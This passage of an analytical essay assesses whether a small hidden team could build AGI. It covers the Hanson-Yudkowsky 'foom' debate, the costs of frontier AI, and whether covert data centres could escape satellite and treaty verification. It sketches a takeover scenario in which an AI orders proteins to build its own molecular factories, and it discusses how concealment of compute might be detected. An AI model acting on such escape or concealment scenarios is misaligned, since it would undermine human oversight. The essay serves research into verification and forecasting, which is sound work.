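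Gains become an explosion only if each one leads to another at least as large. Suppose, using an invented figure, that every percentage point of overall gain lets the system find a further 3 per cent improvement in the part it can change. If that part starts with the same 50 per cent improvement, and all gains are measured against the original performance, the series runs as follows.

| Share of performance the system can improve | First overall gain | Second | Third | Eventual total |
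|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.5% | 0.015% | 0.00045% | About 0.52% |
| 5 per cent | 2.5% | 0.375% | 0.056% | About 2.9% |
| 50 per cent | 25% | 37.5% | 56.25% | No limit |

Each gain is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number *k*, which here is three times the share. When *k* is below 1, the gains shrink and add up to the first gain divided by (1 − *k*). When *k* is above 1, they grow without limit. In this example, *k* equals 1 when the share is one third. So if two projects had equally clever methods, but one could change only its tools while the other could change most of what did its thinking, the first project's gains could shrink while the second's grew.

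The last row assumes that improvements never get harder to find. If *k* begins at 1.5 but falls by a fifth after every round, the gains are 25, 37.5, 45, 43 and 33 per cent of the starting capability, then shrink towards zero. The system ends up roughly three times as capable as at the start. For the first three rounds, someone watching would see each gain exceed the last, as in a real explosion.

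The speedup is also limited when a job consists of stages that must follow one another. Sotala mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *n* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/[(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*] times faster. If *f* is one half, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the overall speed, because people still do the other half at the old pace. If *f* is 99 per cent, the limit is a hundredfold. For such work, the bottom row of the table would not grow without limit unless the AI kept taking over more stages.

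Yudkowsky accepted that a project had to bring in-house as much as possible of what drove its progress. He expected the real "foom" (rapid self-improvement) to begin only when the AI could do AI theory at about the level of someone able to rewrite the field's main textbook. To act in the physical world, he imagined, the AI would send DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, receive the proteins within 72 hours, and use them to make its own molecular factories. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence in a week-old box whose only visible act was ordering some proteins by mail, since the box would have to know enough to build an industry more powerful than everyone else's.

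A small team gains little ground on the rest of the world until its AI takes over most of the work. Yudkowsky gave the example of a project facing a world with a thousand times as many brains. If its tools raise productivity by 50 per cent, then by another 10 and then by another 1, the project becomes about 67 per cent more productive in all. It began with a thousandth of the outside world's ability and still has less than two thousandths. Until the AI takes over, the team depends on its few insights to get recursive self-improvement working before a larger rival does.

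### Why the gains would stay in one place

Rapid growth does not favour any one project if the others are growing in the same way. Yudkowsky often stressed that silicon is much faster than neurons and that an AI could edit its own code. Hanson pointed out that every AI team would have these advantages. "Lots of people have those machines in their basements," he said at Jane Street.

Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it very hard to share what they had learned. If two AIs saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept. Their thoughts would in effect be in different languages, even if both had started from the same source code. If their designs differed, each would find it easier to relearn everything itself than to use what the other had learned. Improvements to the code would be just as hard to trade, since a better memory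 routine for one AI might be useless in another. He said that AI projects in 2011 already behaved like separate species. They imported some published libraries, but mostly wrote their own code and used little of what other systems had learned.

Hanson thought every technology lacks common standards when it is young. The first carmakers did not have to fit their designs to a road system or filling stations. Once an industry had formed, suppliers, repair shops and manufacturers needed compatible parts, and firms with odd standards fell behind. He expected AI designs to converge in the same way, after which improvements would spread from one project to another. Programming languages with many users improve faster than those with few, and he thought an AI working alone would need a huge advantage to make up for the help it lacked.

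Hanson argued from history that it had become easier each time for latecomers to learn from the leaders. By his account, at most a few thousand individuals from the first human lineage became the ancestors of everyone alive. When farming spread, the invading farmers contributed only about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population, because the locals copied them. Western Europe gained still less from starting the Industrial Revolution, at least in numbers of descendants. Hanson called such comparisons useful but weak evidence, which seems right given that there were only three events. Yudkowsky thought the rise of humans was the better precedent, because chimpanzees could not copy the human brain and humans would be equally unable to install an AI's improvements in their own brains. That explains why people would fall behind, but a rival AI might still be able to copy the leading one.

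Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different times. Hanson described a mature industry with common standards, while Yudkowsky described the first prototype that really worked. Designs converging ten years later would not matter if that prototype could take off before any industry formed. But if AI became commercially useful long before it could improve itself, an industry with standards, customers and competitors would already exist by the time it could.

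If success depends on a handful of insights, as Yudkowsky assumed, a large lead is more likely to occur but harder to keep. Each insight may be short enough to explain over lunch, and a member of the Jane Street audience observed that one key idea leaks more easily than a vast database of connected knowledge. Hanson agreed that leaks were normal, but added that when only one thing matters, one team is more likely to have it at some point while the others don't. If each side has thirty small advances, no team gets far ahead. To benefit from a lead based on a few insights, the team has to keep them secret until the AI has finished its rise.

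Yudkowsky thought an organisation could prevent leaks if it was willing to devote enough resources to secrecy, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. Hanson asked why, in that case, firms don't keep more secrets. He thought they accept some leaks in exchange for learning from others. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows its employees will carry ideas to competitors, and expects to learn as much from the people it hires. This exchange makes sense for a team that still needs hundreds of ideas from elsewhere, but not for one that believes it is one idea away from superintelligence.

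Hanson did concede that a project to simulate a scanned human brain might gain a sudden local lead. Such a simulation is useless until it is accurate enough, and then it works about as well as a person. If computers were already cheap when researchers solved the last problem in modelling brain cells, the first group to succeed could run many copies at once, though he thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive. He accepted the possibility of a sudden lead here because he saw a sharp threshold, which he did not believe programmed AI had.

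### *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*

In May 2013 Yudkowsky tried to put the dispute in a form that other people could work on. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what returns an AI would get from reinvesting its thinking in improving its own thinking. He called it a compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the debate in *New report*, the post announcing it.

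Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The physicist Enrico Fermi slowly withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod until *k* reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, but some of the neutrons were released late. The speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round of fission takes as well as on *k*. Similarly, an AI goes through rounds of improvement faster if it can rewrite its software and rent more servers than if it has to wait for a new chip factory. He said that he was not arguing from the analogy, and that nobody understood thinking well enough to predict its threshold as Fermi had predicted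 the threshold for the chain reaction.

He then sketched three cases:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is less than 1. An amount of work *w* produces an improvement of only log(*w*), and reinvesting it gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. If *w* is 1,000, the natural logarithms run 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AIs speed up the world economy, but no single one contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
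- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 even for quick improvements such as new software, and the first AI to get there pulls away.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the third was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder for evolution to find, at least up to the human level. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified and wrote that the difficulty was almost certainly different for evolution, human engineers and an AI.

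Yudkowsky's most useful proposal was that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would prove it wrong. In 2008 Hanson had complained that Yudkowsky's concepts were new and that no community of researchers had tested them, and Yudkowsky had complained that economists' models treated human minds as black boxes that nobody could open or improve. Explicit curves would have given them something to compare. The report left this as an open problem.

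Yudkowsky also thought that groups combine their members' thinking badly, and cited a chess match in which Garry Kasparov played against the rest of the world and won. If a group's output grew only as the square root of its size, a company with 10,000 researchers would produce about 32 times as much as a team of ten, not 1,000 times. In a comment under the announcement, Yudkowsky guessed that teams of up to five scale fairly well and that returns fall off badly by a hundred or a thousand people. A reader mentioned CERN, the European physics laboratory, where thousands of people contribute to a result that no small team could have produced. The chess match favours Yudkowsky's view because chess requires no equipment and one very good player can choose every move.

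Even a large *k* would not show that a small project would win. Yudkowsky asked whether "an AI" or "a global population of AIs" could reach the critical point, and treated the choice between one project and the whole economy as a separate question. The world's AIs might improve one another explosively while each depended on the rest for nearly all of its progress. A team that kept its AI isolated would then miss most of that improvement.

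## What did building frontier AI turn out to cost, and could it be hidden?

In 2012 three people with cheap equipment changed the direction of AI research, much as the small-team forecasts imagined, though their task was far easier than building a mind. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, trained a neural network to recognise what was in a photograph. The training took five or six days on two video-game graphics cards that cost about $500 each. The network, later known as AlexNet, won that year's ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks. At full speed, the two cards could have done about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in six days, and the language model in the earlier training example needs more than three million times as much.

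The team was small and the project was cheap, but the researchers didn't hide it. They entered a public contest and published their method. They also relied on many outsiders, as Yudkowsky's basement team would have, because they trained the network on 1.2 million photographs that other people had collected and labelled.

### The OpenAI emails

Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, helped found OpenAI in 2015, and his emails show how he came to expect far higher costs. OpenAI published the emails during a legal dispute with Elon Musk, another founder. They are good evidence of what the founders wrote, but because OpenAI chose which ones to release, they may leave out other things the founders were considering.

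OpenAI's early funding was modest. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman initially planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless". The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In a February 2016 email that the website Tech Emails later posted, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years.

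That month Sutskever told Musk in an email that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of computers were well worth having but "play a less important role". OpenAI (2024) included the email in a second post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Yudkowsky had written something similar about hardware in 2008.

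By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind, and he gave a technical reason. A laboratory can use extra computers to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and he attributed 95 per cent of progress to the second use. Until recently, researchers had not known how to make hundreds of processors work together on a single experiment, so Google's larger stock of machines had only let it run more experiments at once, and a university group could keep up. Several groups had since solved the problem, and a large cluster could now run an experiment a hundred times as big in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. If he was right, three people with two graphics cards could win in 2012 partly because their richer rivals did not yet know how to train one network on many more cards.

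In July he went further and wrote that if computers were too slow, "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI". He compared AI to physics, where nobody can work out how the universe behaves if their particle accelerator is too small. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to finish the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. This matters to Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement about how many insights a mind requires. If researchers need a big computer to find an insight, a team that lacks money can't make up for it with better ideas, because it will have fewer chances to discover them.

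Sutskever wanted to enlarge OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He expected the machines to cost up to $12 million, and running them for a year to cost $5 million to $6 million. He also wanted to raise the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. He believed that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, and that OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. In January 2018 Brockman proposed growing faster, to 900 people by the end of 2020, and building custom chips and a "massive AI data center". In December 2018 Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

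OpenAI said in 2024 that all the founders had realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. But Sutskever's July 2017 email gives a total for hardware, which could have been spread over many years, and the annual figure first appears in Musk's message. Either way, OpenAI started with a plan for $100 million and within three years had raised its estimate at least tenfold, and probably much more, even though it had every reason to want AGI to be cheap.

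### The price of a training run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the research group Epoch AI, has the best historical figures. It covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. The cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), which means it doubled about every nine months.

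One way to cost a training run is to count only the value its computers lose during the run, plus electricity. AI hardware loses roughly 28 per cent of its value a year, by one estimate, so a run that occupies a cluster for a few months uses up a small part of the purchase price. By this measure, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million, but the machines cost about $800 million to buy. The measure suits a company that will use its machines again. Renting computers at public prices cost about twice as much, on average, as this measure gives. A team that could not rent, perhaps because it was hiding from the companies that own the computers, would have had to raise the full purchase price before it could start.

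If the trend continued, the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Cottier and colleagues noted that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected developers to spend close to that on a single run as early as 2024. OpenAI spent only an estimated $500 million that year on the final runs of all the models it released.

For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of researchers, engineers and managers. Their pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost of development. Computing hardware accounted for 47 to 64 per cent, and electricity for only 2 to 6 per cent. Staff were still a large expense even when the computers cost tens of millions of dollars.

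Cottier and colleagues counted 25 reported contributors to GPT-3 in 2020, 284 to GPT-4 in 2023 and 941 to Google's Gemini models. Far fewer people worked full time. The researchers assumed that a typical GPT-4 contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the model, which is equivalent to roughly 57 full-time staff. For 428 of the people on Google's list, they assumed a median of only about 1 per cent. But they left out operations staff and everyone who worked in the data centres, and neither company would have listed the engineers who designed the chips. The people who had to understand the central design may still have been few enough to fit in one meeting room. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the hardware bill for developing a model rose about 22-fold, from $4 million to $90 million, while the number of contributors rose about 11-fold.

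### Everything before the final run

Before the final training run, developers experiment with models of several sizes, generate artificial data, test ideas that fail, and train models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on rented computers for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to final training runs. The estimate is based on press reports of OpenAI's total expenses and Epoch's own estimates for each released model.

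Denain and Wu (2026) made the same comparison in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million on research compute over a year, 22.6 per cent of it on final runs. Z.ai had spent $216 million, 12.3 per cent of it on final runs. Each company spent around $30 million on final runs and several times that on other research compute.

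These shares have wide margins of error, and they measure spending rather than computation. Computers sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the experiments' share of the FLOP is probably lower. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a smaller gap, with a model's whole development taking 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. But they counted only the work towards one model, while the $5 billion also covers basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

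Denain and Wu point out that a company some way behind the leaders can learn which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's does not. Imitators can also reach a given level of ability for much less money a few years later. But the small-team forecast was about the first AGI, and its builder would have nobody to copy for the last part of the work. Total research spending is therefore a fairer guide to what the early planners would have needed than the cost of one successful run.

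Companies' total spending is a less fair comparison, because much of it pays for answering customers' questions, and a hidden project would have no customers. With that caution, the recent totals are very large:

- Epoch AI put Anthropic's expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, based on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. The same reporting gave $4.1 billion for training models.
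- In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, against $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).
- OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* records.

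Even if a secret project needed only a tenth of OpenAI's 2026 budget, it would have to find $5 billion in a year.

### How this compares with the early budgets

In 2000 Yudkowsky imagined renting an adequate supercomputer for a few days for "a couple of million bucks". A billion dollars is 500 times that. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns it and Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* that it had cost $39.3 billion by October 2026, and expects the figure to reach $72.9 billion in early 2028.

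| Bill | Amount | Compared with $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's two graphics cards | About $1,000 | One two-thousandth |
| GPT-3, hardware for its whole development | $4 million | 2 times |
| GPT-4, final training run | $40 million | 20 times |
| GPT-4, purchase price of the hardware | $800 million | 400 times |
| OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | $5 billion | 2,500 times |
| New Carlisle data centre, October 2026 | $39.3 billion | Nearly 20,000 times |

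Consumer prices in the United States have nearly doubled since 2000, so adjusting for inflation would roughly halve the multiples listed after AlexNet's. The rows also measure different things, since New Carlisle will be used to train and run many models over several years, while Yudkowsky estimated the cost of a single attempt.

Some of the forecast budgets stayed realistic longer than others. Goertzel had wanted 33 people and $25 million over five years. GPT-3 had 25 reported contributors. Its hardware cost about $4 million, which was at least 47 per cent of the cost of developing it, so the total was below $9 million. As late as 2020, then, a company could develop a frontier model with a credited team and direct costs that fitted within Goertzel's plan, provided that somebody else had already bought the computers. GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI, but a forecaster who looked only at what the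 best models cost had little reason to rule out a small team before then. Three years later, GPT-4's final training run alone cost more than Goertzel's entire project.

Yudkowsky's original Plan was also closer to the actual cost than his later ideas. Its highest stage, at $100 million to $1 billion or more, would have been enough to buy GPT-4's hardware. Good's 1965 guess of about a hundred billion dollars came closest.

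### What a gigawatt site needs

The equipment used for frontier AI takes up land and uses electricity, so it can be harder to hide than the money that paid for it. Engineers often describe an AI data centre by its IT power, which is the electricity its computers can draw, excluding cooling and other supporting systems. In November 2026 New Carlisle had about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, had 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data, also lists Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta at 636 megawatts and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio at 471.

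A builder who wants this much electricity has to ask a grid operator for it or generate it on site, and other companies will know either way. OpenAI and its partners are developing seven Stargate sites in the United States with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity. At least three will have their own gas plants because the queues for a grid connection are so long, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* explains. The Financial Times found out that Anthropic had taken over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators in a $3.4 billion deal, and Stan (2026) summarised the report in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*.

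Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which the site must remove. Many sites use large outdoor equipment for this, but New Carlisle, like many of Amazon's data centres, has no external cooling infrastructure. Epoch AI therefore also relies on regulatory filings, third-party reporting and the efficiency of the chips to estimate what is there.

Large data centres need permission to build, and neighbours can object, so these projects are likely to attract attention from people who have no interest in AGI. Anthropic wants to build a 1.44-gigawatt campus in Queensland, Australia. In November 2026 the state government told the local council to postpone its decision for 60 business days while the state finished its rules for data centres, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026). A subsidiary of the oil company Shell had already objected to the project. In a Gallup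 survey that AIAIAI.FYI cites, 71 per cent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area.

The money leaves records too, because few AI developers can pay for such sites out of their own funds. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, but had spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the preceding six months. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains that other companies own the buildings and finance them using Anthropic's promise to pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes other agreements and puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion raised from investors. Anthropic had to disclose these figures because it wanted to sell shares to the public. A private company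 could have kept them out of the newspapers, but its landlords and lenders would still have wanted to know who the tenant was and how it would pay.

### What the satellite tracking found

Epoch AI has shown that outsiders can learn a lot about these sites without anyone's cooperation. In 2025 it launched a public database of 13 sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By November 2026 the database covered 96 sites. Epoch AI put their combined IT power at 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other facility loads. Both figures exceed New York City's peak demand of about 11 gigawatts.

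Epoch AI describes three stages of the work in its documentation. Researchers first find a site through company announcements, news stories, other databases, social media posts or their own earlier work. They then study commercial satellite images of it, along with any available permits and company disclosures. Finally, they use models to estimate its power, computing capacity and cost. The images help check the documents. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study that drew on Epoch AI's project, the Federation of American Scientists warned against relying on permits and company publications alone.

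The database shows that the leading companies' largest sites are conspicuous, and that people with a modest budget can follow their construction. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone has hidden a site. Epoch AI usually starts with a place that somebody has already announced, reported or posted about, so it would probably miss a data centre that nobody had mentioned. The companies it tracks also haven't tried very hard to hide their sites. They want customers, investors and staff, and often announce the sites themselves.

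### Estimates of whether a covert site would be found

Researchers who study how governments could verify an AI treaty have looked more directly at deliberate concealment. They usually measure a site by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would match its computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of a site with 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. An inspector looking for a 130-megawatt site would therefore have fairly few known buildings to consider, compared with hundreds for a 10-megawatt site. According to the paper, electricity use would probably not expose every site, but spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews could add confidence that nobody was running a secret project.

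*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that hiding a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody could rule one out with full confidence, and the same is true of a site equivalent to 10,000. The smallest site that could be found depends on what intelligence agencies can do when they combine all their methods, which the paper describes as hard to estimate from public information. Any precise probability of detection is therefore mostly a guess about the agencies' capabilities.

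The paper also derives a limit from the supply of chips. Manufacturers had produced about 20.2 million, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing. This is a loose limit. If the missing chips were about as powerful as an H100 and one organisation had acquired all of them, it could match New Carlisle, the largest site Epoch AI tracks, which has the equivalent of about 818,000 H100s. The missing chips are much more likely to be scattered among many owners who have nothing to hide.

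None of this helps a small private team much. Treaty researchers worry mainly about a state breaking an agreement, and a state would have a treasury and security services behind it. At New Carlisle's cost of about $48,000 per H100-equivalent of computing power, a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would cost $4.8 billion, and one with 10,000 would cost $480 million. The smaller site would be easier to hide, but it would still cost 19 times as much as Goertzel's whole project. On these figures, Shulman and Armstrong's hidden "AI Manhattan Project" remains conceivable, but a hidden group of ten people would need an extraordinarily rich and discreet backer.

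### Visible buildings and unseen models

A satellite picture can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not what its computers are calculating. The same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' queries, and several companies may share a site. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner. Epoch AI marks OpenAI's use of the Fairwater site near Atlanta as "likely", and Google DeepMind's use of a Google site in Oklahoma as "speculative". AIAIAI.FYI's copy of the data lists no user for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, which at 473 megawatts is slightly larger than Meta's Prometheus.

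The cost of frontier AI has made it hard to hide that a project exists but has done much less to expose its results. OpenAI's founders expected early on to keep some results private. Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup". In 2011, Yudkowsky had described much the same policy for the Singularity Institute.

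In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Anyone could already look up where the companies' largest data centres were and how much electricity they used, but that would not have revealed how capable the unreleased models were, or that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. To learn those things, outsiders depended on the companies' disclosures and on insiders who were willing to talk.

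## How have the forecasts been scored, and what did their authors revise?

By 2022 the largest AI projects were spending billions of dollars, and critics had begun to review the early forecasts. They disagreed more about what the forecasters had actually predicted than about what had happened since.

### The debate book, claim by claim

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn did the most systematic scoring in 2023, using only the book of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. Keeping to one document of more than 700 pages made it harder to cherry-pick good or bad predictions. For each claim that strong evidence had since emerged for or against, 1a3orn asked whether someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years.

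| Yudkowsky's side of the claim | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-built database of facts, was a dead end | Yudkowsky was right |
| Programmed AI would come before emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky looks right so far, but both men had been very unsure |
| AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned | Hanson was right |
| An improvement to one AI would be hard to transfer to another | Hanson was right |
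| Algorithms would matter much more than compute | Hanson was right |
| A good design could do without most accumulated human knowledge | Unclear |
| Simple designs would work across many subjects | Unclear |
| A few deep insights separated AI from human level | Unclear, though Hanson was right about how the work gets done |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or an easy win for Hanson. Yudkowsky lost only three of the five claims, but the small-team forecast depended on those three, because they were his reasons for thinking that a leader's advances would stay with the leader and that the leader would not need much hardware. His two wins matter less here. A basement project could have succeeded whether or not Cyc worked. His prediction that AI would come before emulation helps the small-team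 forecast slightly, since Bostrom had expected emulation to take a lot of equipment.

On sharing, 1a3orn pointed out that AI researchers had settled on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer. An improvement to the transformer would help with speech, text and images. Developers also routinely adapt a network trained for one task to a different task, and they can merge two image generators that began as copies of the same model by averaging their parameters.

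Several readers would have scored the first claim about sharing in Yudkowsky's favor. One argued that companies mostly retrain their systems and reuse surprisingly little. Another said that two language models could hardly exchange knowledge, and that averaging two models works only if they shared a starting point and early training. Others replied that hobbyists were already transferring some of GPT-4's abilities to small open models by training them on its output.

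The objections have some force against Hanson's picture of AIs trading knowledge as firms trade parts, but they give much less support to the idea that a small team could build AGI in secret. Such a team would lose its lead as soon as rival researchers could copy its method, even if the rivals' AI had to learn everything from the beginning. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

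The evidence on compute is stronger. 1a3orn writes that the compute used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and that the extra compute was nearly always key to the better results. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". That is a fair description of AlexNet. Yudkowsky had expected AI to be mostly about algorithms, but he added that he could not rule out a large agency running its project on huge amounts of hardware from the start, so the last ten years did not contradict everything he wrote.

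One reader defended him by imagining that somebody had sent the best AI papers of the 2010s back to 2008 without any modern chips. The reader thought researchers would probably have made a lot of progress on the machines they had, or would have bought more and faster ones once they knew what to run on them. The second possibility weakens the defence considerably, because a team that buys far more hardware to pursue a good idea is no longer a low-budget team.

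How to score the disputed claims mostly depends on what Hanson and Yudkowsky meant. Sam Altman had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred small things, which sounds like Hanson's view. A reader replied that the transformer was itself one simple idea, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in having much more compute and the engineering needed to use it. If the reader is right, Yudkowsky was close to right about how few ideas were missing, but wrong that a small team could do much with those ideas alone.

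Yudkowsky has also claimed more for his old position than 1a3orn could find in the book. In 2021 he recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", which he offered as a hint that one general design could handle many subjects. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. The book has similar passages, but they predict that a human-level AI would have broad abilities, not that its design would be simple.

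### Hanson's misses

Hanson also made some bad predictions. He expected AIs that could use Cyc's database to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. In a comment on Jotto999 (2022), *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Zack Davis said large language models had clearly falsified this. Davis also quoted Hanson's remark that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Language models are far closer to that design than to Cyc, though the way they are made is not quite so simple.

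This affects how much credit Hanson should get for stressing content. Today's models depend on an enormous amount of human writing, but Hanson had praised a project whose staff typed in facts by hand. One of 1a3orn's readers thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning could not work at all, and Yudkowsky has said that Hanson did not think something like GPT-3 should exist.

Christiano thought Hanson's dates were even worse. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in twenty years, and had based a forecast of about 300 years on their answers. Melanie Mitchell, who studies how machines make analogies, had answered 5 per cent. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten of the letter puzzles used in her field, such as what "z" should become if "a" becomes "ab", and it got nine right.

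Hanson could be wrong about Cyc, brain emulation and the date of AGI and still be right that no small project would outpace everyone else, so none of this supports the small-team forecast.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's early record

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should not trust Yudkowsky's probability of catastrophe more than that of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He acknowledged picking examples that suggested overconfidence, and wrote that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He also gave about a 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something in the post.

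He counted two predictions as clearly wrong. Around 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought people would almost certainly misuse it. In 2001 the Singularity Institute's best guess was that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

The 2001 statement is more useful for judging the small-team forecast because it gives a builder as well as a date. One critic of the post quoted the statement's next sentence, in which the institute called its estimate only a guess and "heavily contingent on funding levels". The estimate was therefore partly a plan. It failed, since the date has passed and the institute did not build AGI, but nobody tested whether a well-funded version of the team would have succeeded.

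Garfinkel also examined why Yudkowsky had thought a few people could build AGI. On the hiring page of about 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that the depth of the institute's theory would save time and might let the project "get by with fewer people", provided they were brilliant. Garfinkel admitted that he had not properly read the technical papers behind this, but he doubted them because, as far as he knew, nobody had built anything significant on them in the following decade and a half. This is fairly good evidence that the theory was not the shortcut Yudkowsky expected, though only weak evidence that it was false.

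Garfinkel put the basement scenario in a separate group of predictions that events had not yet settled, and thought it "very likely to resolve negatively". His best argument concerns the size of the human genome, which Yudkowsky had used as evidence that the brain is fairly simple. Garfinkel accepted for the sake of argument that the genome limits how long the program for a mind needs to be, and worked out that about ten million lines of code might then be enough. But even if such a program exists, the main obstacle to producing it could be computing power rather than insight. Yudkowsky's argument about the program's length leaves out the resources a small team would need to find it.

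Garfinkel was less fair about how extreme the scenario was. He wrote that Yudkowsky had suggested economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel's footnote shows that Hanson had brought up the figure, and that Yudkowsky replied it "doesn't sound right" except for the last stretch, after the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected that getting an AI to the critical point would take some number of years. Garfinkel also dated the "brain in a box" remark to 2008, but Yudkowsky made it in 2011, after three more years to consider Hanson's objections.

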